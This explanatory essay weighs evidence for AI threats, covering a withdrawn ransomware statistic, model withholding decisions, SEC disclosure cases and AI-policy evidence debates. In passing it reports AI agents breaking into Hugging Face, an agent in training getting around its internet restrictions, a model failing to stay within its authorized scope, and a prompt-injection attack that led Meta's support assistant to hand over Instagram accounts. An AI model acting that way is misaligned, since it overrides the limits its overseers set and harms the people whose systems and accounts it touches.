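In their table of eight "AI-enabled" groups, Siegel and colleagues cite one source for each group. For four of them, including LockBit, the source is a CISA advisory. Those four carried out 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks. According to Gooding (2025), who writes for the security company Socket, none of the CISA advisories the paper cites mentions AI. The LockBit advisory also dates from June 2023, so it could not have shown how LockBit carried out its 2024 attacks. Elsewhere the researchers cite an online list of criminals who use AI, but they do not explain what it reports about these gangs.

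For Akira, a group with 314 attacks, the researchers cite a web page whose title says the group is "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". They used this forecast to classify attacks from 2024.

Siegel and colleagues have much better evidence that FunkSec used AI. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) concluded that the group's members "appear to use AI-assisted malware development". The comments in their code were in perfect English, though they wrote very basic English elsewhere, and they had released a chatbot designed for malicious uses. This suggests that AI helped an inexperienced programmer write ransomware, a smaller role than running an attack. Check Point Research also doubted the group's list of victims, because some of the data the group leaked came from older hacks. Check Point Research says the group emerged in late 2024, but Siegel and colleagues credit it with 34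 attacks in 2023.

FunkSec accounts for 74 of the 2,811 attacks. If it were the only one of the ten groups that used AI, even the paper's own method would give a share of 2.6%.

Siegel and colleagues also describe ordinary programming as AI. They present Clop's choice of valuable files as an AI capability, but a program can choose files from a fixed list of types, as FunkSec's ransomware does. They call WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that spread around the world in 2017, examples of "AI-powered self-propagating attacks", although a program does not need AI to copy itself from one computer to the next.

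The researchers treat laboratory demonstrations similarly. One of their examples of an autonomous attacker is EyeSpy, which the title of the source they cite calls a proof of concept. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that they have discussed functions "observed in controlled environments", but soon afterwards they call the functions they observed "de facto the standard" for ransomware.

They similarly write that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by more than 1,000% since 2022, citing a press release from the email security vendor SlashNext. The title of the release gives a 1,265% increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT. That figure covers all phishing emails, including those written without AI, and the increase may have had other causes.

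### How the figure spread and what happened to it

MIT Sloan promoted the paper in an article titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. In September 2025, Sivesind wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that "This statistic isn't theoretical" and that AI had powered the attacks. Red Sky Alliance's *AI & Ransomware Together* repeated this almost word for word. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* added in its headline that readers should expect the remaining share to fall further. The strongest version of the claim was already in the paper's subtitle, so these writers did not have to exaggerate it, but none of them seems to have asked what evidence the researchers had.

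Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who had tracked many of the groups in the paper, called it "absolutely ridiculous". He objected in particular to the claim that the REvil gang used AI to set its ransom demands, which none of the cited sources supported. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the paper counted any group known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", without explaining how that use was established. He added that several of the groups had disappeared before 2023.

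The criticism of the method is correct. The point about defunct groups is also fair, but it does not affect the percentage, because REvil and other old names appear in the paper as examples and are not among the eight groups counted. Beaumont and Hutchins also said that many of the groups did not use AI at all, which is harder to establish because AI can help an attacker without leaving a trace.

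Beaumont also said in October 2025 that he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident. His experience counts against the claim that such attacks were the norm, but it is a year old, and evidence of AI's involvement in other kinds of attack has since grown. Gooding cites two broader reports from 2025 that support Beaumont for that period. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, described criminals using AI mainly for phishing, impersonation and sorting stolen data. Verizon's annual study found ransomware in 44% of confirmed breaches, with stolen passwords and software flaws as the main ways in, and contained no evidence that AI was running the attacks.

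MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". In a reply quoted in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Siegel said the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. This position is reasonable, but it undermines the paper's 80.83% figure, which can't be a measurement of AI's role if researchers still need to find a way to measure it.

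MIT Sloan also rewrote its article. The new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, has an editor's note about the removed references and still recommends the same defenses. On December 1, 2026, more than a year after the withdrawal, CAMS's list of new and recent publications did not include a revised paper.

Critics also alleged a conflict of interest. Techzine reports that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on the company's board. Gooding adds that companies pay to take part in CAMS research, and that the paper's advice to adopt AI for managing cyber risk matches what Safe Security sells. The paper also cites Safe Security's promotional material. The title page showed that two authors worked for the company, but many readers probably took MIT's name to mean that independent experts had reviewed the work.

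The conflict of interest helps explain why nobody stopped the paper, but the percentage would be just as wrong if researchers with nothing to sell had calculated it the same way. Gooding's employer also sells security products, and readers can still check her objections against the paper.

Vendors can also present people's fears as evidence of a threat, without counting any attacks. Gooding describes a survey of 1,100 security leaders, sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. CSO Online reported the concern under a headline containing the phrase "with good reason". But the survey measured only what respondents feared, and some of them had probably read the claim that AI was behind 80% of attacks.

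### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

The threats that AI developers warn about often involve their own products. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. It published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

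OpenAI correctly presented its warning about GPT-2 as a threat scenario. Outsiders could test the small version and try to replicate the full model, as two researchers did by August. The scenario did not come true in those first months. AI-written disinformation became a real problem later, with better models, so OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse but apparently too worried about this model.

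Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was also a decision not to release a model to the public. Anthropic gave access to selected companies and software maintainers so that they could repair flaws before others found them. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, it reported results that the model had already achieved:

| What Anthropic claimed | What outsiders could check | What they found |
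|---|---|---|
| The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser | At first, only the few flaws that developers had already repaired, since Anthropic said that over 99% were still unpatched | Published examples were real, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and Mozilla later reported repairing 271 flaws that the model had found in Firefox |
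| The model could find and exploit flaws without human guidance | AISI could test the model itself | It took over a simulated company network that had no security staff |
| The model's abilities were a large advance on earlier models | Other companies could give the published examples to their own models | The security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models recognized several of the same flaws |

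AISLE's result weakens the claim that only Mythos Preview could have found these flaws, but AISLE had shown the small models the relevant piece of code. Searching a whole operating system for them is much harder. AISLE also sells AI tools for finding flaws, so it had a reason to play down a competitor's model.

Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities therefore held up fairly well where outsiders could test them. For months, though, outsiders mostly had to trust Anthropic for the figure of "thousands." The announcement also did not show that criminals had such a model or that one had harmed anyone. A headline that reported a wave of AI attacks based on Anthropic's results would have repeated the ransomware paper's mistake.

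### The charge that fear is marketing

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the affair "primarily a public-relations story promoted by OpenAI". He traced it to a campaign that began with GPT-2. In comments published in Hindustan Times' *Primarily a PR story*, he argued that OpenAI explicitly says its technology is dangerous while implying that it is powerful and deserves large investments and "privileged regulatory status". *Primarily a PR story* adds that strict regulation could hold back smaller and open-source competitors.

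OpenAI's wording gives this argument some support, because its statement about failing to contain a test also mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Warning that a product is too powerful can also make it more attractive to buyers, unlike a carmaker's announcement of faulty brakes.

But disclosure can hurt a company in ways that advertising normally does not. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, so OpenAI was identifying itself as the source of a possible crime. Investigators might have traced the agents to OpenAI anyway, which weakens the disclosure as evidence of candor. OpenAI's later account of the warnings its staff had failed to act on is stronger evidence, because it makes the company look careless without making its models look powerful.

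Outside tests are a better reply, because their results do not depend on why a company issued its warning. AISI's simulated attacks confirmed that Mythos Preview and later GPT-6 Astra had advanced hacking abilities. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' transcripts from the Hugging Face breach, though on terms OpenAI set.

Readers should give less weight to an unchecked claim when whoever makes it has a motive to exaggerate. In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A neutral laboratory and a company that profits from fear would each warn about 90% of dangerous models, but the laboratory would also warn about 5% of harmless ones and the company about 60%. A warning from the laboratory should therefore raise the reader's estimate to about 82%, while one from the company should raise it to only about 27%.

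The company's motive removes most of the warning's value in this example, but the warning still raises the estimate from 20% to 27%. A reader who decides that the model must be harmless because the company profits from the warning has lowered the estimate when it should have risen. Hindustan Times came close to this error when it described the breach as only "automated vulnerability scans on an external repository", although Hugging Face had already announced that an intruder had entered its production systems.

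Thickstun did not deny that the models could break into systems. He expected security to improve over time as long as attackers and defenders had comparable technology, because AI is cheap compared with expert analysis. That is plausible for organizations that repair their systems quickly, but less so for equipment such as the old refrigeration controllers in French shops. Most of those no longer received security updates, so finding a flaw sooner would not lead to a repair.

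### What a costly act shows

A company can back up a warning by pausing training or shelving a release. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, which said the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

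Delaying or withholding a model is harder to explain as marketing than a press release, because the developer loses sales and gives competitors time to catch up. The more a company gives up, the stronger the evidence that it believes its own warning. OpenAI gave up comparatively little by withholding GPT-2, since it was not selling the model. Anthropic gave up public sales of Mythos Preview for a time, but it also got a great deal of attention.

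Outsiders do not know how much the delays cost OpenAI. AISI has also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so shelving GPT-6.1 may have meant replacing it with another version a little later. The company could also have had other reasons to stop. After the Hugging Face breach, a second one would have exposed it to lawsuits and angry customers. A model that ignores limits is also a poor product, so a company might withhold it without believing that it could cause a disaster.

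Even a large sacrifice is direct evidence only of what a company believes. People have sold their homes because they expected the world to end on a certain date, which proved that they were sincere. A developer's belief deserves more weight because it may rest on internal tests and logs that nobody else has seen, but in that case the tests and logs are the real evidence. To learn whether GPT-6.1 Astra was as hard to control as OpenAI feared, outsiders would need to see the results or test the model themselves.

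## How do companies present past incidents as mere possibilities?

Companies can also understate an incident by describing it as something that could happen when it has already harmed them. This is easiest to study in the United States, where publicly traded companies must file public reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company that misleads investors in these reports can face penalties and lawsuits.

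### What "could" implies in a risk factor

A company describes the material risks to its business in the risk factors section of its annual report, called a 10-K. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or keep the shares. The company reports material changes to these risks in its quarterly reports, called 10-Qs.

A typical risk factor might warn that hackers could steal customers' data and that this could damage the company's reputation. Almost any company can truthfully write this, but it also suggests that no such theft has happened yet. Similarly, if someone selling a house knows that the cellar flooded last winter but tells a buyer only that it could flood, the buyer will assume that it hasn't. Lawyers call such a statement a half-truth, because what it says is accurate but it misleads by leaving something out.

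### The Alphabet and Facebook rulings

The main rulings on such statements come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021) concerned a flaw in Google+, a social network, that had exposed users' data to third parties. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, Google and its parent company, Alphabet, concealed the flaw to avoid scrutiny from regulators and the government. Alphabet's annual report for 2017 had warned of such risks in general terms. According to *Hypothetical Risk Factors* (2021), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, the risk was still hypothetical then but had become real by the time Alphabet filed later quarterly reports. Shareholders sued because Alphabet had not updated the warning.

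The Ninth Circuit revived part of a lawsuit against Alphabet that a lower court had dismissed. Cooley PubCo's *Hypothetical risk factors misleading* (2021) explains that the judges found it plausible that Alphabet had left out something important to investors and had intended to deceive them. The judges were deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, not whether Alphabet had committed fraud.

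Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had taken the view that a company can name a risk without implying that it has never materialized. According to Mondaq's *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures*, the Ninth Circuit declined to follow it and relied on SEC guidance about how a reasonable investor would understand such warnings. The Sixth Circuit has a point, since risk factors are about the future and investors know that companies get hacked. But an investor who reads a general warning can't tell an ordinary company from one whose managers have just learned of a breach.

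The Ninth Circuit also distinguished an earlier case in which the company had acknowledged that it was already facing the kind of problems it described. A company can therefore avoid the half-truth by writing that something "has happened and could happen again". *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, instead suggested a disclaimer that the risks a company names may already have materialized. This may protect the company in court, but it gives investors no information about what happened. If every company adopted the disclaimer, investors would learn even less from the word "could".

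In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc*, decided in 2023, the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue over Facebook's 2016 annual report, which had presented the improper use of user data by third parties as "purely hypothetical". Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had already obtained data on millions of Facebook users. But the court upheld the dismissal of claims about two other warnings, on security breaches and on the public losing trust in Facebook's products, because the shareholders had not alleged that either risk had materialized when Facebook filed the report. An incident therefore makes a warning misleading only if it matches the risk that the company called hypothetical.

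The Supreme Court took up Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. Other appeals courts apply the rule more narrowly, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of companies' AI disclosures. The same sentence in an annual report might therefore expose a company to a lawsuit in California but not in Ohio, which is in the Sixth Circuit.

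### The SEC's settlements over the SolarWinds hack

In October 2024, the SEC charged four technology companies over their statements about a hack discovered in 2020. Government-backed hackers had broken into many organizations through Orion, a program made by SolarWinds. Security Affairs' *SEC fined 4 companies for misleading disclosures* lists the penalties, and PYMNTS's *SEC Alleges 4 Companies Downplayed Cybersecurity Incident in Public Disclosures* summarizes the SEC's allegations.

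| Company | Penalty | What the SEC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | It called its cyber risks hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions linked to the SolarWinds hack |
| Avaya | $1 million | It said that the hackers had read a "limited number" of emails and left out other important details |
| Check Point | $995,000 | It described intrusions and their risks in generic terms |
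| Mimecast | $990,000 | It disclosed the attack but not its full extent |

Only the Unisys case is a clear example of a company presenting a past incident as a possibility. Its $4 million penalty also covered a separate charge that Unisys had poor procedures for getting information about incidents into its public reports. According to Willkie's *The SEC Settles Enforcement Actions With Four Companies for Cyber Disclosure Failures* (2024), Check Point's order went further than earlier cases because it faulted a warning for being generic and not tailored to the company. Avaya and Mimecast had told investors about a real breach but were charged over what they omitted.

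The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC's press release, which the blogger Dissent (2024) reprinted in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*. No court tested the evidence, so the orders present the SEC's side. Unisys said settling was in its shareholders' best interests. The SEC accused the companies of negligence, and TipRanks' *Unisys settles SEC investigation into cybersecurity incidents for $4M* notes that the provisions in Unisys's settlement do not require intent.

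Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented, arguing that the SEC was second-guessing the companies in hindsight and relying on details that were not material to investors. They also warned that companies might respond by filling their risk factors with trivial incidents. Their objection is strongest for Avaya and Mimecast, whose investors at least knew that hackers had got in, and weaker for Unisys, whose investors had reason to think that nothing had happened. According to Cleary Gottlieb's memo on the charges, the SEC's answer on materiality was that all four companies sold technology to large businesses and governments, so news of a breach could drive customers away.

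Skadden's *Recent SEC Cyber-Related Enforcement Actions Emphasize the Importance of Robust Disclosure Controls* (2024) treated the dissent as a preview of the SEC under the incoming administration. In November 2025, the SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds itself and the company's security chief. It said the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case", according to Inside Privacy's *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses SolarWinds Litigation*. Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* explains that a judge had already thrown out most of the claims in July 2024, leaving one about a "Security Statement". The dismissal therefore settles nothing about hypothetical risk factors, though it suggests that the SEC is less eager to bring cybersecurity cases. Shareholders can still sue under the Alphabet and Facebook rulings.

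### How 1,901 AI incidents appear in company filings

The court cases show that some companies have described real events as hypothetical, but not how often this happens. In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues published the first study to check whether companies had warned of AI incidents before they occurred. They took 9,001 incidents since 2016 from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and excluded the entries that the monitor classed as hazards. All three sources rely mostly on press reports. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used an AI system involved in an incident.

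Language models sorted both the incidents and the passages about AI in the companies' filings into 24 types of risk, such as security vulnerabilities, privacy violations and fraud. For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had already disclosed that type of risk when the incident began, and whether it did so in its next annual or quarterly report. A company that reported the actual incident also counted as having disclosed the risk afterwards.

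The study excluded most of the 9,001 incidents because they involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI and Anthropic were among those excluded, so the study does not cover the break-ins caused by their tests. The researchers had filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

| Was the type of risk disclosed before the incident? | Disclosed afterwards | Not disclosed afterwards |
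|---|---|---|
| Yes | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| No | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents therefore involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose before or after the incident. The share was lower for security vulnerabilities, cyberattacks and fraud, at 30% to 42%, and much higher for harms to society such as disinformation, at 98%. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves, or 1.7%. Allmendinger and colleagues note that another 2026 study, by Chincholikar and Chawla, found that companies disclosed the specific incident in 1.3% of the cases it traced.

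Companies also rarely changed a warning to reflect what had happened. In 378 of the 845 cases where they had disclosed the type of risk both before and after an incident (45%), the passage about it stayed the same. In another 368 (44%), they changed the wording without adding anything about that type of risk. They added information about the risk in 66 cases (8%), and named the technology, product or harm involved in 23 (2.7%). In the remaining ten, they reported the incident itself. In one of the 23, Tesla named its Full Self-Driving feature in a July 2022 filing after a fatal crash.

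The study matches incidents to warnings loosely, which favors the companies. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The study counts that type of risk as already disclosed because Alphabet had warned that its work on AI "may give rise to risks related to harmful content". Two language models checked 94 such matches. Both found that the warning described the harm in 89 of them, but that it described the harm for the same kind of system or use in only 46 or 51, depending on the model. If that sample is representative, companies had given a specific warning for only about 22% to 24% of the 1,901 incidents.

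The share of incidents with no disclosure depends heavily on how closely a warning has to resemble the incident. It falls from 50% to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. The share also depends on how language models sorted the incidents and passages, though their labels agreed closely with a person's on samples of 100 of each.

### Warnings that could describe the past

The study's researchers gave each passage that disclosed an AI risk one of three labels, according to how the company described the harm.

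| Label | Meaning | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | The harm could occur | A chatbot might give customers false information |
| Elsewhere | The harm has happened to others, or in general | Criminals have used AI to attack other companies |
| Materialized | The harm has happened to the company or through its own AI | The company's cars have been in fatal accidents and will probably be in more |

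In its main results, the study counts a risk as disclosed whichever of the three labels the passage received, and it gives no totals for each label. The 845 cases therefore include both companies that admitted past harm and companies that wrote only of possibilities, so the figure can't be used as a count of misleading warnings.

One case in the appendix involves My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. Snap, the company behind the app, named no AI harm in its February 2023 annual report. In August, My AI posted a strange image as a public story, and Snap confirmed that a glitch had caused it. In October, Snap added a warning that its reputation might suffer "if our AI products fail to perform as intended", although My AI had already malfunctioned. The same passage reported that British regulators were investigating My AI, so investors knew of some real trouble with it.

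In a more serious case, hackers began taking over Instagram accounts on April 17, 2026, by getting Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses. The stolen accounts included those of ordinary users and the retailer Sephora, as well as the former Obama White House account. Some ended up for sale, and others displayed pro-Iranian messages.

Meta had already warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" in its January annual report. In its quarterly report of April 30, it changed several parts of the security warning:

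- In January, Meta's AI projects and other new products "may introduce" additional vulnerabilities. In April, they "have introduced" them.
- AI agents joined the list of those whom attackers might trick into giving away information.
- The risks from AI agents now applied to the people using them as well as to Meta.

The new wording comes close to describing the attack but does not mention that anyone had carried it out. By changing "may" to "have", Meta acknowledged only a vulnerability. The study classes the case as an unspecific revision, a label it gives to changes in a separate, general passage about AI. That seems harsh, because the additions to the security warning closely fit the attack. It is also a reason to be somewhat cautious about the 368 cases in which the new wording supposedly added nothing relevant, especially as two language models checked each other's revision labels on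 only 29 passages.

The April report does not prove that Meta misled anyone. Meta filed it 13 days after the attack began, and may not yet have known about the attack or how many accounts it affected. By contrast, the SEC said that Unisys knew of the intrusions when it called its risks hypothetical.

Some other companies in the study may also have filed their next report before they learned of the incident. Where the researchers knew both when the harm began and when a database recorded the incident, the typical gap was 117 days, longer than the three months between quarterly reports. If every incident is dated by its database entry, the share that companies never disclosed falls only from 50% to 47%, so this delay does not explain the main result. But the researchers looked for revised warnings only in the next report, so the 2.7% leaves out companies that updated their wording later.

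### Why warnings about AI became so common

At the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, 13% of the companies in the study disclosed some kind of AI harm. By the third quarter of 2026, 57% did. The companies' own incidents explain little of this increase. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk, only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. More than 25% of the 972 came in the first quarter of 2024, the first season of annual reports after ChatGPT had been available for a full year.

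Companies apparently added the warnings because AI was a popular topic. The warnings are therefore poor evidence of which companies have had trouble, though they may still be true. Cybersecurity warnings became less informative in a similar way. Research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies that warned of cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include such warnings regardless of how exposed they were.

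### The companies' side

Companies have a good defense against the charge that they hid the 950 incidents. They are legally required to disclose what matters to investors, and courts judge this against the whole business. In December 2018, a warehouse robot at Amazon punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports from before and after the accident mention no AI harm. The accident was serious for the workers, but it was probably too small to affect the value of such a large company. Allmendinger and colleagues say that a missing disclosure does not show that a company broke the law. They argue that the rules should change, because investors' interests are a poor guide to which harms the public should know about.

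A company might also see no reason to keep warning about a problem it has fixed. This reasoning is more persuasive for a single faulty product than for a type of risk, since the company's other AI systems may fail in the same way. Lawsuits and investigations can also continue long after a repair. SEC guidance from 2018 says companies may need to mention past cyber incidents to put a risk in context.

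The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that shareholders cannot sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission, even if the company had a duty to disclose the information, though the SEC can still enforce that duty. A company that never mentions AI risks is therefore less exposed to these lawsuits than one that has suffered an AI incident and then warns investors that one "could" occur.

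## How much should a threat count before it has happened?

Lawmakers often have to decide what to do about a threat before anyone knows whether it will cause harm. Researchers disagree about how much evidence lawmakers should wait for.

### The case for asking for evidence first

Open models are AI models that anyone can download and run, and their developers cannot recall them after release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that the debate over restricting them should focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. A chatbot that repeats information from Wikipedia about a dangerous virus adds little risk, even if its answer looks alarming.

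Their method for assessing marginal risk has six steps:

1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defenses already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. They said these six did not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk, but they did not call the studies wrong.

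They also worked through two examples. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made the images much easier to produce and there were already victims. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had other tools and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. The second finding applies to the models of early 2024. The researchers assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and models have since become far better at finding flaws.

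Kapoor and colleagues advised governments to fund independent research and to consider further measures if it showed a significant marginal risk. Their practical reason for waiting was that some proposed rules would make developers responsible for how others use their models, which developers of open models can't monitor. A mistaken rule could therefore discourage open releases and the outside scrutiny they allow. But the researchers acknowledged that their method does not cover "unknown unknowns" or weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

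### The case against waiting

Bommasani and 16 co-authors later applied similar reasoning to AI policy in general. They wrote that the risks behind "highly committal" measures should "meet a high evidentiary standard". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also appealed to "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements and replies that too high a standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need.

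Some people argue that a threat should count before it has happened, partly because the available evidence is biased. Companies know more about their models' failures than they publish. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens.

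Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 authors who asked for a high standard of evidence, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the article did not disclose.

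The undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the article's argument, but they don't refute it. The historical comparison is selective, because tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change were all real dangers. A list of feared technologies that turned out to be harmless would support the opposite conclusion. The tobacco industry was also disputing existing evidence, since researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1965, whereas there is little evidence for some AI threats.

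The best part of Casper and colleagues' case is their distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their AI systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process rules might require a developer to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents, much as a food company must print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence.

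Critics might object that process rules burden developers and could lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require. They add that if the resulting reports persuade lawmakers to go further, the evidence will have served its purpose. This answer is convincing for large developers, but small ones may find the paperwork harder to afford. Required reports can also become formulaic, as companies' warnings about cyber risks did.

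The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that this proposal gave regulators no particular role. The two sides mainly disagree about whether governments should make such measures compulsory now.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose writing group included Bommasani, Kapoor and Casper, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report doesn't take a side or make policy recommendations.

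### What a clean record shows

People who favor waiting can point out that a system has been in use for some time without causing any known harm. This is evidence of safety, and it is stronger the more times the system has been used.

If each use has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance that *n* independent uses all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

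> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If none of *n* uses caused harm, the rate of harm is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Uses without harm | Upper limit on the rate | Harmful events in 10 million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
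| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

A product with 10,000 harmless uses could thus still cause up to 3,000 harmful events in 10 million uses. This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. But a short record can make people far too confident. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. This figure comes from the exact formula because 3/*n* is too rough for such small numbers.

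The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. Two of the organizations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing. If people notice only one harmful event in ten, the limit becomes 30/*n*, and 10,000 apparently harmless uses are consistent with up to 30,000 harmful events in 10 million uses.

The uses must also be independent. If 100 customers each give an AI agent the same safe task 100 times, the 10,000 results may provide little more evidence than 100 would. A customer with a different task could have a much higher risk.

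An older model's record does not automatically apply to a new model. A security team that relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in AISI's Zero Energy test would have badly underestimated GPT-6 Astra. The older model's record is still useful if the developer has changed little, but somebody has to show that the changes don't matter.

The early lack of prompt-injection cases reflected only what attackers had chosen to do so far, and their choices could change as more companies gave AI agents access to money and data.

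Successful prevention can also make a threat look unimportant. Nobody can tell from the record how many attacks Microsoft prevented by repairing the EchoLeak flaw, but that doesn't show the repair was unnecessary. However, supporters of a useless safeguard can make the same argument, crediting it with every disaster that doesn't occur. To tell useful safeguards from useless ones, researchers need a comparison, such as a simulated test with the safeguard switched off.

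### Estimating a risk that has no record

For rare disasters, a clean record could take far too long to become informative. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would halve the probability of an accident that costs $10 billion. On average, the safeguard saves more than it costs if the annual probability of an accident is above 0.2%. By the rule of three, it would take about 1,500 years without an accident to show that the probability is below 0.2%.

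Somebody therefore has to estimate the probability in another way. In a passage of *AI Snake Oil* that Casper and colleagues quote, Narayanan and Kapoor call it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. They are right that such a number can look far more precise than it is. But a lawmaker who rejects the safeguard as too expensive is also estimating the probability, in this example as below 0.2%.

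One way to assess a threat that has not happened is expert elicitation, in which researchers ask knowledgeable people for probabilities and combine the answers. Another is a controlled trial, which measures a single step toward a disaster without causing the disaster. A trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology used both methods, so readers can compare its results with the forecasts.

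Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

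The main question was how many people would complete all three tasks that represent the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Forecasters had expected 27.0% with AI and 12.0% without. They included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events.

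The forecasters overestimated the beginners' abilities and how much AI would help them. Experts can also err in the other direction, since models solved Zero Energy sooner than AISI expected.

The trial does not show that AI was useless to beginners. With only nine successes in total, the result is compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

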